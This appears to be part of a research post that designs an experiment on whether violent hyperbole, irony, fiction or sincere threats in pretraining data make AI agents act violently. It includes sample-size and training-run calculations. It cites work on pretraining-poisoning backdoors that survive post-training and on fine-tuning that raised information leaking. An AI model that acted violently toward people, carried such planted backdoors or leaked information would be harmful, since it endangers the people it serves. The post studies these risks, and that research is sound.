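The result makes the inheritance view more plausible, because text about ordinary people changed how agents acted. But these documents present people's exploitative motives as fact, which an angry post about a ticket machine does not. If a model learned to treat millions of such posts as sincere plans, it might also learn to treat people as dangerous, and could then become violent towards them or just suspicious. Kumar and colleagues' models did become suspicious after training on documents about exploitative people, and saw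 bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests.

Their study used fine-tuning, so it can't show whether such an effect would survive post-training if it were learned in pretraining. It could in principle, since Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that text planted in pretraining data can affect an agent's actions even after clean post-training.

### The missing experiment

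Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Researchers could do it by writing the same violent content in several registers using shared outlines, as Kumar and colleagues did. These invented examples show what a matched set might contain.

| Register | Example |
|---|---|
| Sincere | "I've bought the petrol. The office burns on Sunday." |
| Hyperbolic | "If they move the meeting to 7 a.m., I'm torching the whole office." |
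| Ironic | "Sure, burn the office down. That'll fix the calendar." |
| Fictional | A story in which Dana tells her boss she will burn the office down on Sunday |
| Neutral | "If they move the meeting to 7 a.m., I'm asking for a transfer." |

Each example would be part of a longer document, such as a forum thread or a chapter. The versions should match in length, subject and how often a fire follows in the text. Otherwise, a model might learn from the outcomes rather than the register. Replies are harder to match because people laugh at jokes and worry about threats. Researchers could train some models on threads with natural replies and others on the posts alone.

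The neutral version is an important comparison because training on harmless text can also make a model behave worse. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning a model on records of harmful tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information in a test from 4.6% to about 24%. Fine-tuning on records of harmless tool use raised it to 15.5%, so more than half of the increase occurred even without harmful examples.

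Ideally, researchers would first remove as much violent exaggeration as possible from the corpus, then add one version of the documents to each copy. They should do this in pretraining, since Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human web pages mostly made models incoherent. Some models should get the documents throughout training and others only near the end, because timing made a big difference in Tice and colleagues' results.

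Penman's result suggests that the models might not have learned the registers, so researchers should check this before testing any actions, for example by having the models predict the replies to new posts.

All the models would then get identical post-training and be tested separately in chat and with tools, since results can differ between the two.

### How many trials and training runs

Suppose the model trained on neutral text acts violently in 2% of trials, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 4%. The usual formula for the number of trials per model is

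n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Smaller effects need many more trials. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 per model. Comparing each of four violent registers with the neutral one also makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would. A standard correction lowers the significance level to 1.25% for each comparison. This increases the number of trials needed per model, to about 1,620 for a rise from 2% to 4%.

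Running more trials can't make up for having only one model of each kind. Two training runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models because their random starting values and the order of the documents differ. Testing one model 10,000 times measures that model precisely, including any traits it acquired by chance. Some of Kumar and colleagues' results varied considerably among three models trained on the same documents.

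The size of the problem depends on how much training runs differ. With R runs per corpus and m trials per run, the variance of the average rate is roughly

σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(R × m)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose that σ is one percentage point and p is about 3%. A true difference of two percentage points would then compare with chance as follows.

| Training runs per corpus | Trials per run | Difference divided by its standard error |
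|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 228 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 228 | 3.0 |

An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires a value of about 2.8. Five runs do much better than one run with the same total number of trials, but researchers would need about ten runs in this example.

Ten runs on each of five corpora would cost about $1.75 million, based on Tice and colleagues' estimate of about $35,000 for each of their models. Those models also couldn't use tools, and larger ones would cost more. A cheaper first step would be to continue pretraining an existing capable base model on a billion tokens, half of them from new documents. But that model would already have been trained on plenty of violent exaggeration, so this would test only the effect of adding more.

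### What each view predicts

The views differ on which models would act violently more often than the neutral one. To test the character view, researchers would also have to give each model an abrasive personality, because under that view an ordinary assistant would change little.

| View | Hyperbole and irony | Sincere threats | Fiction | With an abrasive personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | More violence | More violence | More violence | More violence |
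| Register | No change | Possibly more | Little change | No change after hyperbole or irony |
| Character | Little change | Little change | Little change | More violence, depending on the characters in the text |
| Task | No change | No change | No change | No change |

If the task view is right, telling the models to win no matter what should make them all more violent by about the same amount. If the register view is right, models trained on hyperbole and irony should also mistake fewer jokes for threats.

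Some results would be harder to interpret. If only fiction increased violence, the cause might be that characters in stories make decisions. That would fit the inheritance view but wouldn't show that online rants contribute. If every violent register had the same effect, the models might have learned to associate offices with fires without learning anything from how people talked about them.

Finding no difference between two models would not rule out a small one. If each model acted violently in 2% of 1,140 trials, their true rates could still differ by about 1.1 percentage points, and variation between training runs would add to that uncertainty. A difference of that size might be tolerable in an agent that only books meetings, but it would not be in one that can launch missiles.
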